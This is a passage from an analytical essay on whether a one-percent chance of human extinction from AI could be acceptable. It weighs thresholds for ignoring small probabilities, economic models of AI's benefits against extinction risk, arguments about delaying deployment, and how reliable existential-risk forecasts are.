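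(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …,

which has no limit. Yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. The French naturalist Buffon had a child play 2,048 games, and the average prize was about 5 crowns.

In an essay of 1777, translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010), Buffon asked how small a probability must be before people can ignore it. His mortality tables showed that a man of 56 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the next 24 hours. Men of that age do not worry about dying today, so Buffon concluded that any probability this small should count as zero. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had told him in a letter of 1762 that 1 in 100,000 would be better, because many of the men who die on a given day are already ill, and a healthy man who feels no fear faces a much smaller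 risk than the average.

In *Memoirs of my life and writings*, the historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people ignore such risks but disagreed that they should. He attributed this to "thoughtlessness, rather than … reflection". He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether we would feel perfectly easy if our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets.

The idea still has defenders. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake, because otherwise they may well gamble their way into poverty. He has in mind the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in exchange for a tiny chance of a fantastic reward. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, does not choose an exact threshold but assumes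 it is below 1 in 100.

| Proposed threshold | Size | One percent is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Pruss's assumption | Below 1 in 100 | More than 1 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Common regulatory threshold | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
| Martin Peterson, a risk philosopher | 1 in 1 trillion, as a clear case | 10 billion |

One percent is above every threshold in the table, but some lower forecasts are not. The superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction by 2030 is well below Buffon's threshold, though their forecast of 0.38 percent by 2100 is 38 times that threshold.

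The answer can also depend on how someone divides up the risk. Buffon's man of 56 can dismiss a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every morning, but over a year those chances come to about 3.5 percent. A one-percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is slightly above Buffon's threshold for each year and far below it for each day. Pruss raises a similar problem with a game that pays a randomly chosen number of dollars, from minus one up to a very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payout is so unlikely that a player who ignored small probabilities would ignore every possible outcome. In the same way, someone could divide AI extinction into thousands of detailed scenarios and dismiss each one as too unlikely.

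*Against the De Minimis Principle* builds a general argument from cases like these. A 1 in 10,000 risk might seem negligible in a world of 100 people but not in a world of billions, so any threshold has to depend on how many people are exposed. If each town judges a chemical only by the risk to its own residents, every town may ignore it even though someone in the country is almost certain to die. To avoid this, a regulator would have to consider the whole population, now and in future, along with every other risk those people will face. Nobody can do that, and requiring it would defeat the purpose of a threshold, which is to make decisions simpler.

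In another of the paper's examples, an official has to choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. An official who treats that risk as zero has to call the paints equally good, even though the safe one is plainly better.

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to repair the idea by basing the threshold on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how probable it is. A one-percent probability doesn't correspond to any fixed degree of abnormality, so a person could accept the estimate and still argue that extinction is too abnormal to consider. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject Smith's version too. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either remains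 fanatical or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The risk researchers Aven and Seif, however, defend thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice, even if the theory is untidy.

This dispute matters little for a one-percent estimate unless someone adopts Smith's approach or divides the risk into small pieces. Both sides can agree that a one-percent chance of human extinction deserves attention.

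### What can spending change?

A large expected loss does not by itself justify spending. If nobody could do anything about a one-percent chance of extinction, the right amount to spend on preventing it would be zero, although the expected loss would still be 80 million lives. What matters is how far the money lowers the probability. Americans break even when

reduction in risk × 340 million people × $10 million = cost.

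| Spending | Reduction needed to break even | One percent would fall to |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 34 million | 0.999997% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 0.9997% |
| $310 billion (1% of US output for a year) | 1 in 11,000 | 0.991% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of US output for ten years) | 1 in 1,100 | 0.91% |

*Counts only American lives, and values future lives and dollars the same as present ones.*

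By this measure, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it removed only about one part in 3,400 of a one-percent risk, and it is hard to be confident that it would achieve less. Spending 1 percent of output for a decade is much harder to justify, because it would have to remove about an eleventh of the risk, and nobody has shown that safety research can use $310 billion a year productively. If other countries shared the costs, more would be worth doing, since their citizens would be safer too.

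Some of these reductions are below Buffon's threshold even though the risk is far above it. A strict follower of Buffon might agree that a one-percent risk is serious and still refuse to fund a programme with a 1 in 340,000 chance of preventing extinction. That person would have to reject thousands of such programmes one at a time, even if together they would remove the whole risk.

Money may not be the best way to reduce the risk. According to Gowers, Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians can, especially in the short term. Such a treaty might cost governments little to run. Its main drawback would be that people would wait longer for medicines, income and other benefits, or never receive them.

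## Could the benefits of AI justify a one-percent chance of extinction?

Regulators approve medicines with dangerous side effects when patients stand to gain enough from them. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and make everyone far richer, giving it up would also lead to deaths, and a one-percent chance of extinction might be worth accepting.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is one of the few people who have said publicly how much risk they would accept for such benefits. He did so in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

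Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He gave that estimate a few weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he saw a chance of about 2 percent, the same figure, that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

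Aaronson's examples of what a very powerful AI might reveal included proofs of famous mathematical conjectures and the true quantum theory of gravity. If a less powerful AI could find some of these answers, those answers would not be a reason to build a more dangerous one.

### How long should people use a dangerous AI?

Aaronson's 2 percent is a personal judgement. Economists have tried to derive a figure from the way people already trade money against risks to their lives. Before his work on safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. If people use it for T years and then stop, their expected well-being is proportional to

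e^(−δT) × u(c).

The first term is the chance of surviving the T years. The second is the well-being a person gets each year from consumption c, on a scale where being dead counts as zero.

One more year of use raises consumption by g × c. If u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar, the gain is g × c × u′(c). The loss is δ × u(c), because there is a chance δ of losing everything. The gain exceeds the loss as long as

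u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using the AI until this value equals growth divided by annual extinction risk.

The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year of it is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. With 10 percent growth, another year of AI would add $4,000 to what each person can consume every year from then on. A 1 percent annual risk of losing years worth $250,000 each is an expected loss of $2,500 a year, which is less than the $4,000 gain, so people should go ahead with AI. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to $5,000 and they should stop at once.

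The answer changes as people grow richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life matters more. How quickly this happens depends on their relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being more than a sixth above today's American level. At 3, the limit is a twelfth.

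| Relative risk aversion | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | At 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Stop at once |

*Assumes 10 percent growth a year.*

With a risk aversion of 2, people would stop when consumption reached about $63,000 a year. With log utility, they would continue until it reached about $2.2 million, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.

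Jones admits that the annual risks are "completely made up", and chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. One percent a year is also far higher than a one-percent chance by 2100, which works out to about 1 in 7,400 a year. At that lower rate, people with a risk aversion of 2 should use the AI for about 47 years and accept a total risk of 0.6 percent. With a risk aversion of 3, they should use it for 24 years and accept 0.3 percent.

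### A single gamble

The danger may instead come all at once, when someone first puts a superintelligence to use. Jones's second model covers this case. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, either everyone dies immediately or life continues with much faster growth. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is

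1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI that proves safe).

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

One percent is below every figure in the table. For cautious people, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because their well-being is already close to its ceiling. At a risk aversion of exactly 1, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to prefer higher values of risk aversion.

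Longer life makes a much bigger difference than wealth because it does not run into that ceiling. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year, and the 1 percent death rate brings the total discount rate to 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of future well-being worth a third more. Even if nobody became any richer, it would take a 25 percent chance of losing the whole stream to cancel that gain.

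By the same arithmetic, an AI that raised life expectancy from 100 to about 102 would offset a one-percent chance of extinction. This is probably the best argument for accepting one percent, since it needs only modest medical progress and applies even to people who care little about becoming rich. But only the years that people wouldn't have gained without AI should count. Jones assumes death rates would never fall without AI, whereas ordinary medicine would probably add some of those years anyway.

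Jones reports only one case in which a one-time risk of one percent is too high. If people barely discount the future, have a risk aversion of 3, and gain unlimited wealth but no extra years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 0.9 percent. As discounting disappears, this limit falls to zero, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit in the barely discounted case rises to 91 percent, because the longer lives of later generations then count almost in full.

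### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result with a similar model. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI runs the economy. In their central case, safe AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, relative risk aversion is 1.5, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. A planner acting for humanity would then accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction, so a one-percent chance would be more than three times the limit. The limit falls to about 0.001 percent if risk aversion is 2, and rises to 45 percent if it is 1 (log utility).

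These limits differ from Jones's largely because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on a year of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean someone could survive on roughly a dollar a year. In their central case, a year of life is therefore worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. For an American, that is about $17 million for each year of life. Using Jones's value of six in their formula raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

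Anyone who cites 0.28 percent against a one-percent risk would have to defend that very high value of life. A one-percent risk would be acceptable in both models at the value American agencies use, provided that AI did bring growth on this scale.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. In their central case, the planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 percent, well-being 196 years from now counts for only 0.28 percent as much as well-being today, which is why the two limits match. Many people would find it monstrous to make themselves richer in a way that was certain to kill their descendants. Their objection would be to the discounting, and it applies to any estimate of acceptable risk that relies on a rate this high.

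Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people should give up to make AI safe if nobody can stop its development. Here they use log utility, which makes people relatively willing to gamble. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The case closest to one percent combines a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction with a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up about 25 percent of consumption every year to remove both risks.

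Because the economy would be growing by 30 percent a year, people consuming a quarter less would reach each level of wealth only about a year later than they otherwise would. By this reckoning, removing the danger would be worth a delay of about a year.

### Is losing everyone together worse?

Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify accepting less risk.

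Growiec and Prettner give a reason to be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to separate risks of the same size. When people die separately, the survivors can have children and humanity can recover, but it can't recover from extinction. They cite evolutionary research suggesting that natural selection should make us more averse to the shared risk. They don't add a specific penalty for it, and only suggest that a different discount rate could stand in for one.

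The penalty would have to be fairly large to rule out one percent. With a risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's limit is 4.9 percent, so each death in an extinction would have to count about five times as much as a separate death. If AI also halved the death rate, the factor would rise to 29. Weights of this size are not outlandish, since on the steep Dutch line for industrial accidents, a death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 100 times as much as a death in one that kills ten.

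### An operation on everyone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people now alive might gain from taking far larger risks. He leaves future generations out of the calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will die eventually unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that would otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

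Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A chance x of immediate extinction would then leave people with a longer life on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. For a one-percent risk, the average person would need a life expectancy of 40.4 years to break even, a gain of less than five months.

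The 97 percent limit shows the problem with relying on average life expectancy alone. The same test would justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom does not recommend a 97 percent risk, and he points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His more detailed models therefore give less weight to years added to an already long life.

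This objection is much weaker against a one-percent risk, because justifying that risk doesn't require assuming that people would live for 1,400 years. A treatment that gave everyone five extra years would add about 12 times as many years of life as the risk would be expected to take away. A bigger weakness is that the argument leaves out everyone who might live later, and no treatment could make up for their loss if humanity went extinct.

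### Would AI make other extinctions less likely?

Superintelligence might help future generations too, if it protected humanity from other dangers. Suppose that the chance of extinction from all other causes is b without AI and would be b′ with it. A one-percent chance of extinction from AI would leave humanity more likely to survive if

0.99 × (1 − b′) > 1 − b,

which means that AI would have to lower the other risks by about one percentage point.

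AI could not make up for a one-percent chance of extinction by preventing natural disasters, because the upper limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, adds up to less than 0.01 percent by 2100. But Toby Ord's estimates imply about a 1-in-15 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century from causes other than AI, mostly human activity. AI would have to remove roughly 15 percent of that risk to offset its own one percent.

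The benefits could also continue long after 2100. If other dangers carried a 0.05 percent chance of extinction each year and AI permanently halved it, the reduction would add up to one percentage point in about 40 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares a one-time risk from AI with continuing risks of this kind. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity", though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

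Growiec and Prettner are more doubtful. AI might design vaccines and help enforce nuclear disarmament, but it might also design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely. They add that the risk from AI appears to be several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk AI could remove. But this argument depends on the risk from AI being high. A one-percent risk would be smaller than Ord's estimate for the other dangers.

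Binder also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, because they will die anyway if they wait too long, while humanity could wait for centuries. Better safety techniques could persuade such people to go ahead sooner, and so may not reduce the overall risk.

### Would it be better to wait?

A comparison between risky AI and no AI leaves out the option of building AI later, when it may be safer. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Whether to delay depends on how many lives AI could have saved in the meantime.

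Bostrom calculates how long to delay launching superintelligence for different levels of risk and rates of safety progress. If the risk is known to be one percent, his advice is nearly always to launch as soon as possible. The longest delay he finds is 3.6 months, and that assumes medicine has already greatly reduced the death rate without superintelligence. This is because people in his model have 40 years left on average, so each has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year of waiting, while even a perfect safety programme could lower the risk from AI by only one percentage point.

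But Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay. It spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are not about to die. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a year's wait would be worthwhile if it removed about four-fifths of a one-percent risk. A month's wait would have to remove only about a fifteenth. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. If new treatments took years to reach people, waiting would do even less harm.

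In practice, nobody would know that the risk was one percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also covers decision-makers who start with no idea whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between, and who learn about it from safety tests. Even when the true risk is one percent, they should wait up to 1.6 years on average, depending on how fast safety improves. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and then pausing briefly before wide release.

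Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer to launch AI. Suppose the risk from AI starts at one percent and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.05 percent chance of extinction a year. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points and adds only 0.05 points of risk from the other dangers. Waiting remains worthwhile for about seven years, until the AI risk has fallen to 0.5 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best choice under the same assumptions about AI is to launch immediately.

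Any real pause could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including research moving to less careful countries, rivals cheating on an agreement, and a short pause turning into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Even so, in *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

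### Risks people choose for themselves

Some people have accepted a roughly one-percent chance of death, including climbers on the highest Himalayan peaks, astronauts on the Space Shuttle and patients having major heart surgery. But they chose the risk for themselves, usually knew the danger, and put only their own lives at stake.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on consent and medical need. A surgeon must have the patient's agreement, and most people are not seriously ill. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy children. A one-percent chance of immediate death shortens the expected life of a child with 80 years left by almost ten months, but that of someone with six years left by only about three weeks. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people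 do.

Under Jones's rule, the acceptable risk also depends on how rich someone is. At a risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should tolerate an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8 percent. By this reasoning, the wealthy heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. Growiec and Prettner think they are probably the opposite, judging by their public behaviour and careers, and that competition could push them into taking the gamble anyway. Those who build a successful superintelligence might also win profits and glory that nobody else would share.

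Supporters of AI can reply that a ban also takes away people's choice, since someone with a fatal disease might gladly accept a one-percent chance of extinction for the hope of a cure. Aaronson similarly asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity or the car. But none of those inventions seemed likely to kill everyone, so people who disliked them could expect to live through the consequences and fix some of them.

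People's willingness to climb mountains or undergo surgery is poor evidence of what risks they would let others impose on them. Whoever decides whether to accept a one-percent chance of extinction needs some authority to act for everyone, and a large expected benefit does not provide it.

### What a defender of one percent has to assume

Anyone who defends a one-percent risk has to mean the total risk, not the risk from each new system. Five systems in a row, each with an independent one-percent chance of causing extinction, would carry a total risk of 4.9 percent. That would use up all the risk Jones allows at a risk aversion of 2 if AI brought fast growth but did not lengthen lives.

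The benefits also have to reach most of the people who bear the risk. If everyone gained five months of life expectancy, the average person would break even. If only one person in ten could get the new treatments, each recipient would have to gain about four years to produce the same average, and the other nine people would bear the risk without gaining anything.

Someone who defends taking the risk and counts only people alive today can argue that AI would give those people longer and richer lives. A defender who also counts future generations has to believe that AI would lower other extinction risks by at least a percentage point, or that it would improve future lives enough to make up for the chance that they never happen. Both have to decide how much worse it is for everyone to die together than separately.

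The hardest assumption to defend is that there is no better option. Most of the limits that Jones, Growiec and Prettner calculate show only when risky AI is better than doing without it. If developers could get nearly the same benefits from less powerful systems, or halve the risk with a few months of testing, accepting a one-percent risk would be a mistake even though it is below those limits.

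## Can a forecaster's one percent be compared with a regulator's one in a million?

One percent is 10,000 times one in a million, but that ratio means little if the two numbers measure different things. The FDA's number is a deliberately cautious upper estimate based on animal experiments, while a forecaster's one percent is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent.

The FDA reports the top of a plausible range, while a forecaster's one percent is usually a best guess. A forecaster who followed the FDA's practice would report a higher number, so in that respect the usual comparison understates the gap between the two risks. But it could also overstate the gap, because animal experiments limit how far wrong the FDA can be, and nothing similar limits the error in a forecast of extinction. One percent could be thousands of times too high without anyone being able to tell.

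### Five percent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found evidence of errors on this scale during its 2022 tournament. It also asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers were 5 percent for all causes and 2 percent for AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says he suspected that people who name a small percentage often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. The researchers went back to the same group and showed them about ten known probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a particular person during their life (1 in 300,000), and that a random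 newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" after examples | First answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Two percent is 20,000 times the FDA's one in a million, while 1 in 30 million is a thirtieth of it. The same people therefore put the risk from AI far above the standard or well below it, depending on how the researchers asked.

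The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99 and of odds as running into the millions, or they may have taken their sense of scale from the examples. When the researchers removed the smallest examples in a further round, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger could not tell whether those people had misjudged the probability or just wanted to say that the risk was very low.

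The second set of answers is not clearly better than the first. Someone who sees even a one-percent chance of all-out nuclear war by 2100 could put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million only if they believed such a war would have less than a 1 in 150,000 chance of killing everyone. A person might hold that view after studying the subject, but few of the respondents are likely to have studied it.

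None of these people took part as experts. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or specialists. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critique of one of the institute's later surveys, cites the result as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. One of the survey's authors replied in November 2025 that the result mainly reflected how hard it is to measure very low probabilities, and that the institute was testing for such effects in its new panel of experts.

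People who work with probabilities would probably change their answers less, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the second format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 1,000, the median would fall from 3 percent to about 1 in 33,000.

### When one percent means "very unlikely"

Other surveys suggest that many people use one percent as their smallest answer above zero. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed in a percentage for the chance of human extinction. For the next 50 years, 34 percent answered zero and 19 percent answered exactly one. Only 5 percent gave an answer in between, a range that includes every probability from one in a billion to one in 101. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would probably have rounded it to zero or one percent.

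An earlier survey by Randle and Eckersley built the rounding into its answer scale. The lowest option was 1 in 100, with the label "No chance, almost no chance", so people who believed extinction was impossible had to choose the same answer as those who gave it a one-percent chance.

Medians can be very unstable when answers bunch like this. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 people an identically worded question and had them choose from a list that included several options below 1 percent. One group's median was 1 percent and the other's was 0.00001 percent, 100,000 times lower. If about half of each group chose tiny probabilities and the rest chose 1 percent or more, a few extra people on either side could move the median from one range to the other.

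In a US survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common answer for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent, so the cluster at one percent doesn't mean that the public as a whole sees little danger. People who think the risk is low may also give a figure higher than one percent. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

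The tournament's forecasters were able to use smaller numbers, since the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001 percent. The worry applies more to estimates people give in essays and interviews. Belrose and Pope explained at length why they expected AI to be controllable, but their reasons could equally support 0.3 percent or 3 percent.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

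The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Forecasters have tried comparing AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

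That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. About a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to distinguish on the report's graph.

A forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right, because the usual scoring rules barely punish people for overestimating rare events. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is

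score = ln(probability given to what actually happened).

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and does not happen. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who said one in a million scores almost exactly zero. One who said 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high, scores ln(0.99), or about −0.01, only a hundredth of a point lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule to show with 95 percent confidence that the other forecaster is better. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

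They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Researchers who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. The logarithmic rule adds to the bias because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster does better by choosing a number near the top of their range.

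Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a genuine one-percent risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, perhaps even stopping AI development. That is why they want better evidence before a government acts on such an estimate. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They instead favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. In a later essay they call for resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand harm from AI. For example, they would fight AI-written scam emails with better filters, safer browsers and staff training, rather than try to build an AI that cannot write such emails, which would also block legitimate uses.

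### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Evidence gathered since 2022 supports part of their case. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, about 11 on each side of the argument. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly moved closer together. Even the most informative event they could think of that might happen by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

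Yet the two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over 1,000 years, they put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI at 30 percent, compared with 40 percent in the worried group. Much of the disagreement was about timing, so a government would have misunderstood the sceptics if it took their 0.1 percent as a sign that AI was safe.

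Forecasts with nearer deadlines offer another partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress. That error gives some reason to think their estimates for the next few decades were too low, though it can't show whether they misjudged what an advanced AI would do.

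In their later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero, and they put AI takeover in this category but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, objects that nuclear forecasts are also highly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two teams of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The project admits that AI is harder to forecast, but regards this as a difference of degree.

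The AI Futures Project also compares the argument to early scepticism about Covid-19. In March 2020, some commentators extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions. The project thinks the second group mistook great uncertainty for evidence of safety. One example proves little, since many alarms come to nothing. But the project's point, that not knowing whether a risk is large is no reason to act as though it were small, doesn't depend on how often alarms are right.

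A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay made a similar reply in the comments. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it? The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the danger is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. Better email filters would do some good if the danger is negligible, but would do little against a superintelligence.

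Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction by 2100 usually includes whatever the forecaster expects people to do about the risk. This also complicates comparisons with safety limits, because a regulator estimates the risk from a stated exposure before deciding what to do about it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the forecast risk might be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible mistake. Similarly, a forecaster might put extinction from AI at one percent only because they expect governments to step in, in which case governments could not use the forecast as a reason to stay out.

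The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who would restrict AI to justify their probabilities. Aircraft regulators put the burden on the manufacturer, but no regulator can demand proof of safety against every imaginable danger. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, nobody would believe two people who announced, without evidence, an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years. A fair rule would require critics to give some reason to think a danger is real, and then require the developer to show that it is small.

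### Why doubt does not make the risk low

If a very low estimate is unreliable, it has much more room to be too low than too high. Ord and colleagues showed this for particle colliders, where even a small chance of a mistake in the safety argument can outweigh the tiny risk the argument predicts.

Their reasoning also applies to the two answers that members of the public gave about AI. Suppose someone thinks that either 1 percent or 1 in 30 million is the right probability of extinction, and gives the higher figure a chance w of being right. Their overall probability is

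w × 0.01 + (1 − w) × 1/30,000,000.

If w is one half, the result is about 0.5 percent. If the person is 99 percent sure the lower figure is right, w is 0.01 and the result is about 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. That is still 100 times the FDA's level, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the lower figure is wrong. To reach one in a million, the person would have to be about 99.99 percent sure.

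Few arguments deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 percent of the cases studied. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results, though many were only slips in rounding or copying. Besides errors in calculation or reporting like these, an argument can use a theory that doesn't apply or a model that leaves out something important.

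The same doubts hardly affect a one-percent estimate. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. If the true risk in that case is zero, the overall estimate falls to 0.95 percent. If it is 10 percent, the overall estimate rises to 1.45 percent. Anyone who is more than 95 percent sure of extinction should also allow for mistakes, which in that case means lowering the estimate.

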